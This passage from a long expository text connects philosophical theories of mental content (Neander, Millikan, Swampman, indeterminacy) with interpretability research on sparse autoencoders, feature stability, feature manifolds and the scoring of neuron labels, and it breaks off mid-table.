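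Neander argues that her verdict also fits the science of vision, which holds that a visual system first represents the visible surfaces of things. The main objection again concerns the retina, because the cells respond even more directly to patterns of light than to dark objects. She answers that selection favoured the response to light as a means of responding to objects, not the reverse. Bergman notes that several philosophers think this answer fails.

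Ruth Millikan looks instead at the system that uses the signal, which she calls its consumer. In the frog, this is the mechanism that aims and fires the tongue, and its function is to feed the frog. On her account, the signal's content is whatever had to be true for the signal to help the mechanism succeed in the past. There had to be food where the frog snapped, so the cells stand for frog food, and they are in error when they respond to a pellet. Light on the retina is also easier to rule out as the content, because it doesn't feed the frog.

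But success required more than food, because the fly also had to be free of infection and no crow could be waiting to eat the frog. Critics say that Millikan's theory therefore yields absurdly detailed contents, such as "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan has replied that the content must also be something the producing system can detect. Manolo Martínez has argued that, in the relevant sense, producers generally can detect such conditions.

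Paul Pietroski invented a creature called the kimu to show that Millikan's theory of meaning can give odd results. Kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things trigger. They enjoy this state, so every morning they climb a hill to look at something red. The climb happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, so the mutation spreads. According to Millikan's theory, the brain state means "fewer snorf this way", and Millikan accepts this. Yet a kimu might never have seen a snorf, and would walk into a crowd of them if someone planted a red flag there. The label "red" is therefore better for predicting what kimu do, but an explanation of why they have the brain state at all has to mention the snorf.

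In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga separates two difficulties that these examples combine. Horizontal indeterminacy is about which link in the chain of causes a signal represents, from the fly through the light to the retina. Vertical indeterminacy is about which property of a single link it represents, such as being small, being a fly or being nutritious. Artiga's example is a group of dragonfly neurons that stay silent until a target of the right size moves in the right direction, and that guide the insect to its prey in 95% of attempts. Artiga thinks Millikan's theory solves the horizontal problem, because the dragonfly catches prey and not a pattern of light, but doesn't solve the vertical one. This seems right, since knowing what a signal is for rules out many possible contents but still leaves more than one.

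### Swampman and learned functions

Theories based on functions make content depend on history, which can have strange consequences. In Donald Davidson's Swampman thought experiment, lightning strikes a swamp and, by pure chance, produces a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of Davidson. The duplicate behaves exactly as Davidson would. But natural selection didn't produce it, so on a strict teleosemantic theory its parts have no functions and its thoughts aren't about anything.

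Many people take this as a refutation. Dretske replied with a story about his old car, a Tercel. A storm in a junkyard accidentally assembles a replica, identical except that the needle on its "fuel gauge" doesn't move with the amount of fuel. Nobody designed the gauge to measure fuel, so it isn't broken, even though people may want to say it is. Dretske thought people should revise their intuitions about Swampman in the same way. Other defenders compare content to water. A liquid that looked and tasted like water but had a different chemical composition wouldn't be water, however strongly people felt that it was.

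Language models didn't evolve either, so it is hard to explain what their internal states represent with a theory that relies on evolution alone, as Landau and Keren (2026) point out in *The Concept of Representation in ML*. They recommend Nicholas Shea's approach, in which functions can also come from learning and design. As they describe it, Swampman would have no settled contents at first, but would acquire them by interacting with the world, getting feedback and developing stable patterns of success. A network could acquire contents through training in the same way.

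Shea's extension doesn't help much with the frog, whose detector is probably innate. Bergman counts Shea among the writers who have suggested that such cases may have no single right content.

Fodor's objection to learned functions is that training doesn't settle which function was learned. Suppose a teacher trains someone to recognise dogs, and right after training the student mistakes a fox for a dog. The fox would have triggered the same state if it had appeared on the last day of training, so one could equally say that the student learned "dog or fox" and applied it correctly. Appealing to the teacher's intention to teach "dog" assumes that intentions already have content. Fodor also objected that there is no clear moment when learning ends, but this has less force for a network whose developers stop training and fix its weights.

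If a unit's content depends on the network's history, two networks with identical weights could differ in what their units represent. An ordinary copy would represent the same things as the original, because its weights come from a network that someone trained. Identical weights produced by a random number generator, an astronomically unlikely coincidence, would lack that history, as Swampman does. On these theories, researchers can't determine what a unit represents just by inspecting the network. They would also have to know something about what it was trained to do and on which data.

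### Questions that data can settle, and questions they can't

Underdetermination and indeterminacy can look alike to someone writing a label. In underdetermination, the available evidence fits several descriptions, but further evidence would favour one of them. In indeterminacy, several descriptions would still fit even with all the evidence. *Living with semantic indeterminacy* (Bergman, 2024) defines a theory of content as indeterminate if at least one state meets the theory's conditions for two or more contents at once.

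Research on frogs has run into both. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes studies in which frogs hunted cardboard cut-outs with the general shape and movement of worms just as they hunt real worms. This suggests that frogs hunting real worms aren't reacting to something that only a living worm has, unless the cut-outs set off some other mechanism. But the result doesn't decide between Neander and Millikan. Neander can say that the frog correctly detected a worm-like shape, and Millikan can say that it mistook cardboard for food.

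A small made-up network shows where one kind of question ends and the other begins. Suppose developers train it to recognise stop signs, using only pictures of red octagons, which are stop signs, and blue circles, which aren't. One of its units has an activity of 1 on every red octagon and 0 on every blue circle. The labels "red" and "octagon" fit equally well. So do other descriptions, because the unit might add up evidence from colour and shape or might require both. Let r be 1 if a sign is red and 0 if it isn't, and let o be 1 if it is an octagon and 0 if it isn't. Four possible rules for the unit's activity all agree on the training pictures:

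| Rule for the unit's activity | Red octagon | Blue circle | Red circle | Blue octagon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| o | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ½r + ½o | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| r + o − 1, with negative results set to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

So far, the problem is underdetermination, because more pictures of the original two kinds would never distinguish the rules. One red circle and one blue octagon are enough to distinguish all four.

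Suppose the unit follows the first rule, and the network is shown a no-entry sign, which is red and round. The unit becomes active, and the network wrongly answers "stop". Neander's and Millikan's theories, applied to this case, disagree about whether the unit made an error. On Neander's, the unit acquired the function of responding to red during training, so it worked correctly and the mistake happened later in the network. On Millikan's, the later layers used the unit to identify stop signs, which succeeded in training because the red things were stop signs. The unit's content is therefore "stop sign", and its response to the no-entry sign was a false alarm.

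Testing the unit on more pictures couldn't show which of these answers is right, because each fits the unit's activity on every possible picture. The training history doesn't settle the question either. Training would probably have changed the unit if it had included no-entry signs, but it didn't include any. The developers certainly wanted a stop-sign detector, but relying on what they wanted means appealing to the teacher's intentions again.

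### Whether the remaining indeterminacy matters

Bergman thinks philosophers should accept that some contents are indeterminate. The alternative contents for the frog's cells are few and form an orderly sequence, and nobody seriously proposes that the cells stand for distant helicopters. Saul Kripke described a much worse indeterminacy, which would make meaning impossible because a word's past uses would be compatible with any future use. Bergman's 2021 paper instead compares the frog's case to vague words such as "bald". No exact number of hairs marks where baldness begins, but people still communicate well with the word. Likewise, if a talking frog heard a sentence that was indeterminate between "there's a fly over there" and "there's a small, dark, moving thing over there", it would still know enough to act.

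Bergman's positive argument starts from the disagreement among philosophers. To test a theory of content on the frog, they need to know which answer the theory should give, and after decades they still can't agree. Perhaps each side has correctly described a different property of the cells, one that explains what makes them fire and another that explains why they are useful, and they disagree only about which property to call "content". In the 2024 paper, Bergman still defends this view but concludes that vagueness is probably a different phenomenon.

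Artiga disagrees. People normally assume that a mental state has one content, even when they don't know what it is. Accepting indeterminacy in dragonflies would probably mean accepting it in many of the unconscious human processes that cognitive science describes, which Artiga considers a poor start for a general theory. Artiga adds that even those who accept this should prefer a theory that avoids indeterminacy.

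Bergman's view is easier to work with for someone labelling units. A label for the unit in the road-sign network could include both that it responds to red and that in training this picked out stop signs. Readers given only "stop sign detector" would expect the unit not to respond to a no-entry sign, and readers given only "red detector" would not know what the network does with the information.

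### From frogs to networks

Researchers have begun to apply these arguments to artificial networks. Landau and Keren discuss the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 proposal that large models trained in different ways are converging on a shared representation of reality. The evidence is that two inputs that produce similar activity in one model tend to produce similar activity in another, and that this match improves as models get better. Landau and Keren object that this evidence shows only that the models organise their inputs alike. Because it is entirely correlational, it can't show what any internal state represents or when that state is mistaken.

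Landau and Keren also cite a 2026 paper by Gröger and colleagues, which found that larger models offer more opportunities for chance correlations. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, many of the reported matches disappeared, although some of the more local ones survived. Landau and Keren suggest that the disjunction problem may therefore have practical consequences. The finding is important, but it concerns chance correlations, which better statistics can remove, whereas the disjunction problem would remain even if every correlation were genuine.

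Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, want interpretability researchers to separate a representation's vehicle, the part of the network that carries the content, from the content itself. Researchers can identify a direction precisely and still be wrong about what it stands for. One of their examples is a popular technique that erases a property from a network's activity by repeatedly removing the directions from which a simple classifier could read it. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding argues that this technique can't distinguish the property a researcher has in mind from others confounded with it, so a change in the network's behaviour after the erasure doesn't show that the network was using that property. In the road-sign network, for example, erasing everything that predicts "octagon" in the training pictures would also erase "red".

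The distinction between the two kinds of question can be useful in research on whether language models have beliefs. Two research groups trained classifiers to tell from a model's activity whether a statement was true, and one of them described this as extracting the model's belief. Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that such classifiers generalised badly. They also argued that a state isn't a belief unless the system uses it to guide suitable behaviour. Other researchers responded with new datasets and interventions on the model, which was the right response to underdetermination and made some of the rival descriptions less plausible. Even if a state passes every such test, we may still need a theory of content to decide whether it stands for "true" or for something that always accompanies truth in the data.

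### What would make "coffin" an error

Baker and colleagues distinguish three ways in which scientists use the word "representation". At the first level, a state represents anything it carries information about. At the second, the information must also be useful for some task or in a format that the rest of the system could use. At the third, the system must actually use it. They give the example of a brain area that responds to faces and, they suppose, also to electrical sockets that look like faces. At the first level, this area correctly represents "face or face-like object", and it can be wrong only at the higher levels. If its task is to identify people, its response to a socket is a mistake, and the mistake affects behavior if it makes someone greet the socket.

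Ronge and colleagues found that the Llama latent labelled "references to coffee" was also active on "coffin", which raises the same question. Most automatic labels are based on the passages that activate a latent, which is evidence of the first level. On that evidence alone, the latent represents "coffee or coffin", or simply the letters "coff", and its activity on "coffin" is no more an error than its activity on "coffee". Fodor's theory also seems to favour the letters, because neither word's effect on the latent depends on the other's, and both words seem to activate it because of their spelling.

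On Millikan's theory, what a latent represents depends on how the later layers use it. When Ronge and colleagues turned the latent down, the model avoided the word "coffin", which suggests that the later layers use the latent's direction to produce that word. If so, the latent was doing something useful and its label was wrong. If the latent's activity had instead made the model mention hot drinks in a sentence about a funeral, there would be a good case that the network had misrepresented a coffin as coffee.

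The latent is also part of the SAE, not the original network, and was trained to help the SAE's decoder reconstruct the network's activations. By that standard, it is wrong only when it makes the reconstruction worse, whatever word is in the text. A researcher who counts "coffin" as a false alarm is therefore measuring how well the label fits. The researcher would need evidence from the network's later layers to conclude that the network had confused the two words.

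## Whether a network has one correct set of features

The latent that responds to both "coffee" and "coffin" came from one SAE. Another SAE trained on the same layer might have had a separate latent for each word, or none for either. If the network has one correct set of features, researchers could in principle say which SAE came closer to it. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is unique (there are no alternative versions), complete (it leaves out nothing necessary) and atomic (its units can't be divided into smaller parts). A set could have any one of these properties without the others.

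### Six latents or nine

Smith's coloured shapes example shows why an SAE might miss the atoms even when they exist. Suppose the network's six directions, three for colours and three for forms, are perpendicular and have length one, and the network stores a blue square as blue + square. An SAE with one latent per direction reconstructs this exactly using two latents, each with an activity of 1, so its sparsity penalty is 2λ.

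Another SAE has nine latents, one for each combination. Its "blue square" latent points halfway between blue and square. Since that direction also has length one, the latent needs an activity of √2, or about 1.41, to reconstruct the blue square. The reconstruction is again exact, but the penalty is only 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the nine latents whenever the SAE is large enough to include them. A top-k SAE has no penalty, but with k set to 1 it would also reconstruct the inputs better with the nine, because one of the six latents could reconstruct only the colour or only the shape.

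All of this holds even if every later layer reads colour and form separately, because the SAE's loss depends only on the activity in one layer, not on how later layers use it.

The two SAEs differ on new combinations. If red triangles never appeared in the training data, the first SAE could still reconstruct one as red + triangle. The second would have learned only eight latents, each of which includes a colour other than red or a form other than triangle. Latents can't have negative activity, so none could cancel another's unwanted colour or form, and no sum of the eight would be exactly a red triangle.

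The same incentive continues beyond nine latents. Imagine an SAE with one latent for every data point, each pointing in the direction of the layer's activity x on that data point. Leaving aside the constant b, a single latent with activity ‖x‖ reconstructs x exactly, for a penalty of λ‖x‖. No exact reconstruction can have a lower one, because a sum of directions of length one can't be longer than the total of their activities:

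‖x‖ = ‖z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ‖ ≤ z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ

So an SAE that memorised its data would have the lowest possible penalty, but it would show nothing about what any two data points have in common. A lower loss therefore doesn't always mean that an SAE is closer to the network's own variables. Real SAEs are far from memorising their data. The largest one that Bricken and colleagues trained had 131,072 latents for 8 billion data points.

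### What a larger SAE adds

Latents become more specific as SAEs grow, a pattern called feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues traced it for base64, a way of writing computer data as strings of ordinary characters. They found one base64 latent in an SAE with 512 latents, three in an SAE with 4,096, and many more in an SAE with 16,384. Of the three, one responded mostly to letters and another mostly to digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until the team noticed that it responded to base64 strings that encode readable text.

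These divisions reflected real differences in the model's predictions. For example, the digit latent gave much less support to another digit coming next. The team attributes this to the model's tokenizer, which groups neighbouring digits together, so one digit token seldom follows another.

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an idealised set of "true features", which an SAE with unlimited latents would return. Many of these features would be close variants of one another, and a smaller SAE would cover each cluster with a few broader latents. SAE size would then matter less than it seems, since a small SAE would summarise the full list. The memorising SAE complicates this conjecture, because an SAE with unlimited latents would get the lowest loss by listing data points. Some latents also merged with others from one size to the next, so the splitting did not form a tidy tree.

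Leask and colleagues tested whether the extra latents in a larger SAE were only finer versions of the old ones. They compared eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 latents, trained on the same layer of GPT-2, and two trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B. They added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one, a procedure they call stitching. If adding a latent improved the reconstruction, it carried information that the smaller SAE had missed. If the reconstruction got worse, the latent duplicated information already in the smaller SAE. In that case they replaced the overlapping latents with the larger SAE's versions.

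Testing every combination would have taken too long, so the researchers sorted the latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two directions that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Adding GPT-2 latents with a similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller SAE tended to improve that SAE. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smallest SAE had a similarity of about 0.3.

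The smaller SAEs were therefore incomplete as well as coarse. There might still be a size beyond which SAEs reveal nothing new, and Leask and colleagues didn't test the very large SAEs that Anthropic has trained. But their other finding is harder to reconcile with the idea that larger SAEs approach a complete list of atoms. The larger SAEs combined units as well as splitting them, so some of their latents were close to several latents in a smaller SAE, as "blue square" is close to both "blue" and "square".

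### Taking the Einstein latent apart

To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 directions of a large GPT-2 SAE. It learned to rewrite each one as a sum of directions from a set of only 2,304, using four on average. One of the original latents responded to Albert Einstein, and the meta-SAE rewrote it using units for science, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words that start with a capital E. It rewrote a latent for the Android operating system using units for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

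The team then gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the labels of each latent's parts and asked which of five latents they came from. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, while guessing would have been right for 20%. The wrong options were random latents, so this was a fairly easy test. As stronger evidence, the parts closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size trained directly on GPT-2. When the researchers replaced the parts with those latents and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE did only slightly worse.

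Many latents in a large SAE are therefore at least partly combinations of latents from a small one. It is less clear whether they are only combinations, because the meta-SAE explained just 55% of the variance in the latents' directions. Max Planck was also a famous German scientist, so whatever distinguishes Einstein from him may be in the other 45%.

A successful decomposition also doesn't show that the parts are more basic to the network than the whole. One can rewrite "cat" and "car" in terms of their sum and difference, but that doesn't make the sum and difference more basic. To find out whether GPT-2 treats Einstein as one thing or several, researchers would have to look at what its later layers read, which the meta-SAE doesn't capture. Researchers also chose the meta-SAE's size, so the question of how many parts there really are applies to its parts too.

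### Changing only the random seed

Even at a fixed size, an SAE's latents depend on the random values its weights start with, which are set by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. If a network had one set of features and SAEs reliably found it, the seed would affect only the order of the latents.

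Two SAEs can learn the same latents in a different order, so Paulo and Belrose paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other, choosing the pairs that maximized average similarity. They did this once for the encoder's weights and once for the decoder's directions. They counted a latent as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 30% of the latents were shared between two SAEs with about 131,000 latents each, trained on part of Llama 3 8B. The figure was 42% for two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each, trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M.

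Training more SAEs only slightly increased the share of latents with counterparts. Among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia model, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these unshared latents were hard to label, but some were clear. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and a vague label about single characters inside longer words. A researcher who had trained only the second SAE might never have learned that the model distinguished such names.

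Top-k SAEs were less consistent than those trained with the ordinary sparsity penalty. Earlier studies of smaller SAEs with that penalty had found that more than 90% of latents were shared. Longer training increased the overlap, and adding latents reduced it.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) treats agreement between training runs as a precondition for finding any true set of features. It calls an SAE identifiable if separate runs on unlimited data would give nearly the same directions and activities, apart from the order and sign of the latents. Researchers can check agreement without knowing the true features, and poor agreement would mean that at least one of the SAEs had missed some of them. For example, if a network had exactly as many true features as each SAE had latents, two SAEs that shared 30% of their latents could not both have found more than 65% of the true features,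 because they would then have shared more than 30%.

This argument assumes that each SAE is large enough to learn all of the network's true features. If the network had many millions of them, two SAEs with 131,000 latents each could learn only true features and still overlap very little. The clear labels on some unshared latents fit this possibility. So does the finding that shared latents tended to be active more often, because both SAEs might learn the common features and then fill their remaining latents with different rare ones. Disagreement between seeds is therefore good evidence that no single SAE is complete, but weaker evidence that the network has no correct set of features.

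Agreement between runs would not prove that a set of features is correct either. SAEs trained on the coloured shapes could learn the same nine combinations on every run, even though the network in that example uses six directions.

### Unstable latents in stable regions

A larger study suggests that much of the disagreement between seeds has a pattern. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 top-k SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on the same GPT-2 layer. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a latent with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs had a match and unstable if at most 5% did. About 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable.

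Removing the stable latents did much more damage than removing the unstable ones, both to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions when the team put the reconstruction back into the model. This was true even though the team removed four unstable latents for every stable one, to compensate for the unstable latents being active less often (on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44% for stable ones). The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable latents, which more often described phrases or grammatical roles.

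These are averages over ordinary text. A latent for something rare but important, such as a dangerous request, could have a tiny average effect but a large effect on a few inputs. So the result doesn't show that unstable latents are safe to ignore in general.

Gerasimov and colleagues then found that the unstable latents of different SAEs largely occupied the same region of activation space. The main dimensions spanned by one SAE's unstable latents also accounted well for those of another SAE, even though the individual directions rarely matched.

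An artificial example shows how this could happen. The team built data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 8 active at a time. Eighty of the features pointed in generic directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The SAEs found the plane but divided it up differently, because many other sets of directions in it serve about as well as the original 20.

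This can explain some of the instability in GPT-2, although Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that it may not explain all of it. The shared region in GPT-2 is much less restrictive than a plane. By the team's measure, the number of dimensions the unstable latents spread over is about 60% of the layer's total, compared with 80% for the stable ones.

More training didn't remove the unstable latents, whose share levelled off at around 8% after 10 billion tokens. SAEs with the ordinary sparsity penalty had almost no unstable latents and so agreed most with one another, but they reconstructed the network's activity less well at a comparable level of sparsity.

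### Properties that need more than one dimension

Different SAEs may also find different features because some properties don't fit on a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues studied the days of the week, which GPT-2 and a larger model, Mistral 7B, arrange in order around a circle. One could also describe this circle as two one-dimensional features, as in the clock-face example, so they needed a test for when such a division is legitimate.

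Engels and colleagues define a feature as a function that assigns a point, in one or more dimensions, to each input on which it is active. They call it reducible if some choice of axes splits it into parts a and b in either of these ways:

1. The parts are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Latitude and longitude might be an example.
2. The parts are never active together, as with separate directions for different breeds of dog.

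Positions on a circle meet neither condition. If the horizontal coordinate is 1, the vertical one must be 0, so the two aren't independent. They also aren't alternatives, because at most positions both are nonzero. By this definition, the circle is one two-dimensional feature. Real data seldom meet either condition exactly, so the team treated the question as a matter of degree and measured how close each candidate came.

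An SAE will normally represent the circle with a set of latents spaced around it rather than with two latents, for the same reason that it tends to use a single latent for a blue square. Engels and colleagues therefore grouped latents with similar directions, reconstructed the activity from one group at a time, and looked for shapes. The groups for days, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 groups from GPT-2 on the team's measure of irreducibility.

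*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) trained SAEs only on points from a circle, a simple example of a manifold (a smooth shape such as a curve or a surface). The loss kept falling as dozens of latents divided the circle more and more finely. The paper raises the concern that an SAE could use its latents to divide common shapes instead of finding rarer features. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish this local solution from a global one, in which a small group of latents spans the whole shape. Under the local solution, seven latents could be accurately labelled "Monday" to "Sunday", and the list would still omit the order of the days.

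That omission matters only if the network uses the arrangement. To test this, Engels and colleagues asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions correctly and Llama 29, and both did much better on a similar task with months. The team then moved the model's position on the circle to that of another day and set the rest of the layer's activity to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activity.

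The model therefore reads the day or month from the circle, but it doesn't necessarily do its arithmetic by moving around it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B answers "what month is six months after August?" with ordinary addition. It adds six to eight, gets 14, and converts this to February. Moving the position on the circle would still change the answer, because it would change the number the model starts with.

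There is also doubt about whether the circle represents times between the days. Engels and colleagues found that "very early" and "very late" shifted a day towards its neighbours, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reproduced these shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, but they were at most about 6 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size.

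Gupta and colleagues also gave the model sentences to complete, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the day's representation halfway to the next day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move off the circle changed it by one to two hours. In another test, they moved the representation in an early layer steadily around the circle. Activity in later layers changed little near each day and quickly between days. They concluded that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie on a circle.

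This partly supports using seven latents, since a latent for Tuesday then corresponds to a real state of the network. Describing how those states are arranged still takes two dimensions. Weekdays are discrete, though, and quantities that vary more smoothly may be different. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied a counting task in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When text has a fixed line width, the model has to track how many characters are already on the line to predict where the next line break comes.

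Gurnee and colleagues found that the model represents this count as a position along a curve that occupies a few dimensions. Each latent in a family responds to a stretch of the curve, much as place cells in an animal's brain respond to different locations. Parts of the model then transform the curve to determine where the line should end. Someone who labelled each latent with its range of counts would have described every latent correctly but missed that together they represent a single quantity, and so missed the simplest account of the computation.

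### Many explanations of one small network

The problem extends beyond SAEs. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation of a network's behaviour ever meets the usual standards. They borrowed the term "identifiable" from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data would determine its parameters uniquely. They used networks small enough to check every candidate explanation.

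The main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several algorithms can do this. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another checks whether only the first is 1, then whether only the second is, and accepts either case. To explain the network, researchers have to identify which algorithm it uses and which neurons carry out each step.

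One research strategy is to find a part of the network that can perform the task on its own and then interpret its neurons. Méloux and colleagues found 85 parts that computed XOR perfectly, each with an average of 536 consistent ways to interpret its neurons as logical operations. Another strategy is to start with an algorithm and look for neurons that behave like its steps when researchers intervene on them. Méloux and colleagues tested only two algorithms and found 159 ways of matching steps to neurons that passed this test perfectly, including at least one for each algorithm.

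Many of these explanations differ only in which neurons carry out a step, so the raw totals exaggerate how different the explanations are. But both algorithms got perfect scores, which is a problem because intervening on a network is supposed to show which algorithm it actually runs.

The number of explanations grew rapidly with the size of the hidden layers. None of the trained networks had exactly one interpretation under the first strategy, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement under the second. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one.

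It is uncertain how far this applies to language models. An XOR network has only four basic inputs, so many explanations can fit it, while a language model has to handle vastly more inputs, which may rule out more explanations. Méloux and colleagues found some support for this idea. When they trained a network to compute several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell as they added functions, up to about four, with no clear change after that. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 parts that could each do the task. The extra constraints in a large model may reduce the number of explanations, but nobody has shown that they reduce it to one.

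Stricter standards might help. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's internal states, and to justify leaving out any component. They also question whether an explanation needs to be unique. Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations of classical mechanics, for example, describe the world in different terms and make the same predictions.

### What separately trained networks have in common

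The best evidence that some features don't depend on the researcher's method comes from comparing networks. Bricken and colleagues trained two small language models with different seeds, then trained an SAE on each. They matched each latent in one SAE to the latent in the other whose activity on the same text was most similar. The Arabic script latent had a correlation of 0.91 with its best match. The median over all latents was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for individual neurons matched the same way.

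Finding such similar latents in two separate models suggests that they are not just artefacts of SAE training. As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 whose weights were still random. The share of stable latents fell sharply, although automatic labels could still score well. Stable latents therefore seem to depend on something the network learns in training.

The latents in Bricken and colleagues' two models matched less closely in their effects on the output. Each latent makes some next tokens more likely and others less likely, and for the two Arabic latents these effects had a correlation of only 0.23. Another pair had a correlation of 0.98 in activity but a negative correlation in output effects. Both latents responded to an abbreviation for a scientific journal and raised the probability of the full stop that follows it, but they had unrelated small effects on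 thousands of other tokens. The team regards most of these small effects as interference on tokens that were already very unlikely. When the researchers counted only effects on the tokens that came next, latents with similar activity usually had similar effects.

The two models also had the same design and the same training data. Detecting Arabic helps any model predict text that contains it, so the agreement may be due as much to the text as to how neural networks work. The agreement is still enough to make "Arabic script" more than a convenient fiction. It doesn't show that every latent has a counterpart in the other model, or that the shared latents can't be broken into simpler features. For example, two models trained on coloured shapes could both represent "blue" and "square" separately, while their SAEs both have a single latent for "blue square".

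### Choosing a level of detail

Some researchers have stopped looking for a single correct level of detail. They place features on a range that runs from individual memorised cases, through groups of cases that the network treats alike, to the basic variables of its computation. For a network that names coloured shapes, these would be a list of pictures, the nine combinations of colour and form, and the two variables themselves. If all three descriptions predict the network's answers on every picture it is ever given, none of them is false.

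The coarser groupings can be useful even when the network doesn't compute with them. Software testers often divide possible inputs into classes that a program should treat alike, and test a few from each. Researchers could use nine latents the same way, provided they had checked that the network behaves uniformly within each class. Sometimes there is nothing more basic to find. A model that can give a celebrity's date of birth has probably memorised it, so a unit for that one fact may be as good a description as any.

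The basic variables have a clear advantage when the inputs change, as the missing red triangle shows, but they are also the hardest to establish. Arguably, researchers have confidently identified features as the real primitives of a computation only in small networks trained on tasks such as clock arithmetic, where the right answer follows a known rule.

Leask and colleagues recommend that researchers try SAEs of several sizes and keep whichever suits the task. Paulo and Belrose likewise regard an SAE's latents as one useful way to divide up the activity, rather than an exhaustive list of what the model uses. An incomplete list is fine for someone who wants a unit for steering, since they only need one that works. It is much less reassuring for enumerative safety, because a different seed or a larger SAE may produce units that weren't on the list.

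## Scoring a label: too broad or too narrow

Whichever SAE researchers choose, its latents still need labels, and even a good latent can have a bad label. Suppose a latent is active only on pictures of pets. The label "animals" would be too broad, because it also covers bears, and "dogs" would be too narrow, because it leaves out cats. To find faults like these, researchers use the label to predict when the latent will be active, then check the predictions.

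### From a label to a prediction

Researchers have done this in many ways, but Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) show in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that almost all the methods fit one framework. In outline, it has four steps:

1. Choose a set of inputs, preferably ones that nobody used to write the label.
2. Run the network on them and list the unit's activity on each.
3. Make a second list that records whether each input has the labelled property.
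4. Calculate a score from the two lists.

The second list can come from an annotated dataset, paid raters or another AI model. Researchers can also have a model write new inputs that contain the property. Many scores need yes-or-no values, so researchers often set an activity threshold and count the unit as active only above it, for example on the 5% of inputs where its activity is highest.

The third step is hard because labels are often vague. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues discuss this problem in the labels that OpenAI produced with GPT-4. It is unclear whether the label "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" covers question marks. Another label mentions "pizza and related food items", which could mean all Italian food or just the ingredients of a pizza. More than 30% of OpenAI's labels contain the phrase "related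 to". Vague labels are hard to prove wrong. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be better for high-stakes descriptions.

### The pets neuron

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the two kinds of fault with an imaginary neuron that is active only on pets. The test set has six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Let A be the number of pictures that activate the neuron, L the number that have the labelled property, and B the number that do both. Three scores follow:

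specificity = B / A

sensitivity = B / L

intersection over union (IoU) = B / (A + L − B)

Specificity is how often the property is present when the neuron is active. Sensitivity is how often the neuron is active when the property is present. IoU is the number of pictures that both have the property and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one of these.

Oikarinen and colleagues treat the neuron's activity as the truth and the label as the prediction, so their "recall" is specificity and their "precision" is sensitivity. Papers that treat the neuron as a detector of the property swap the meanings of the two words.

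| | Dog | Cat | Dog | Bear | Monkey | Flamingo | Specificity | Sensitivity | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron's activity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | | | |
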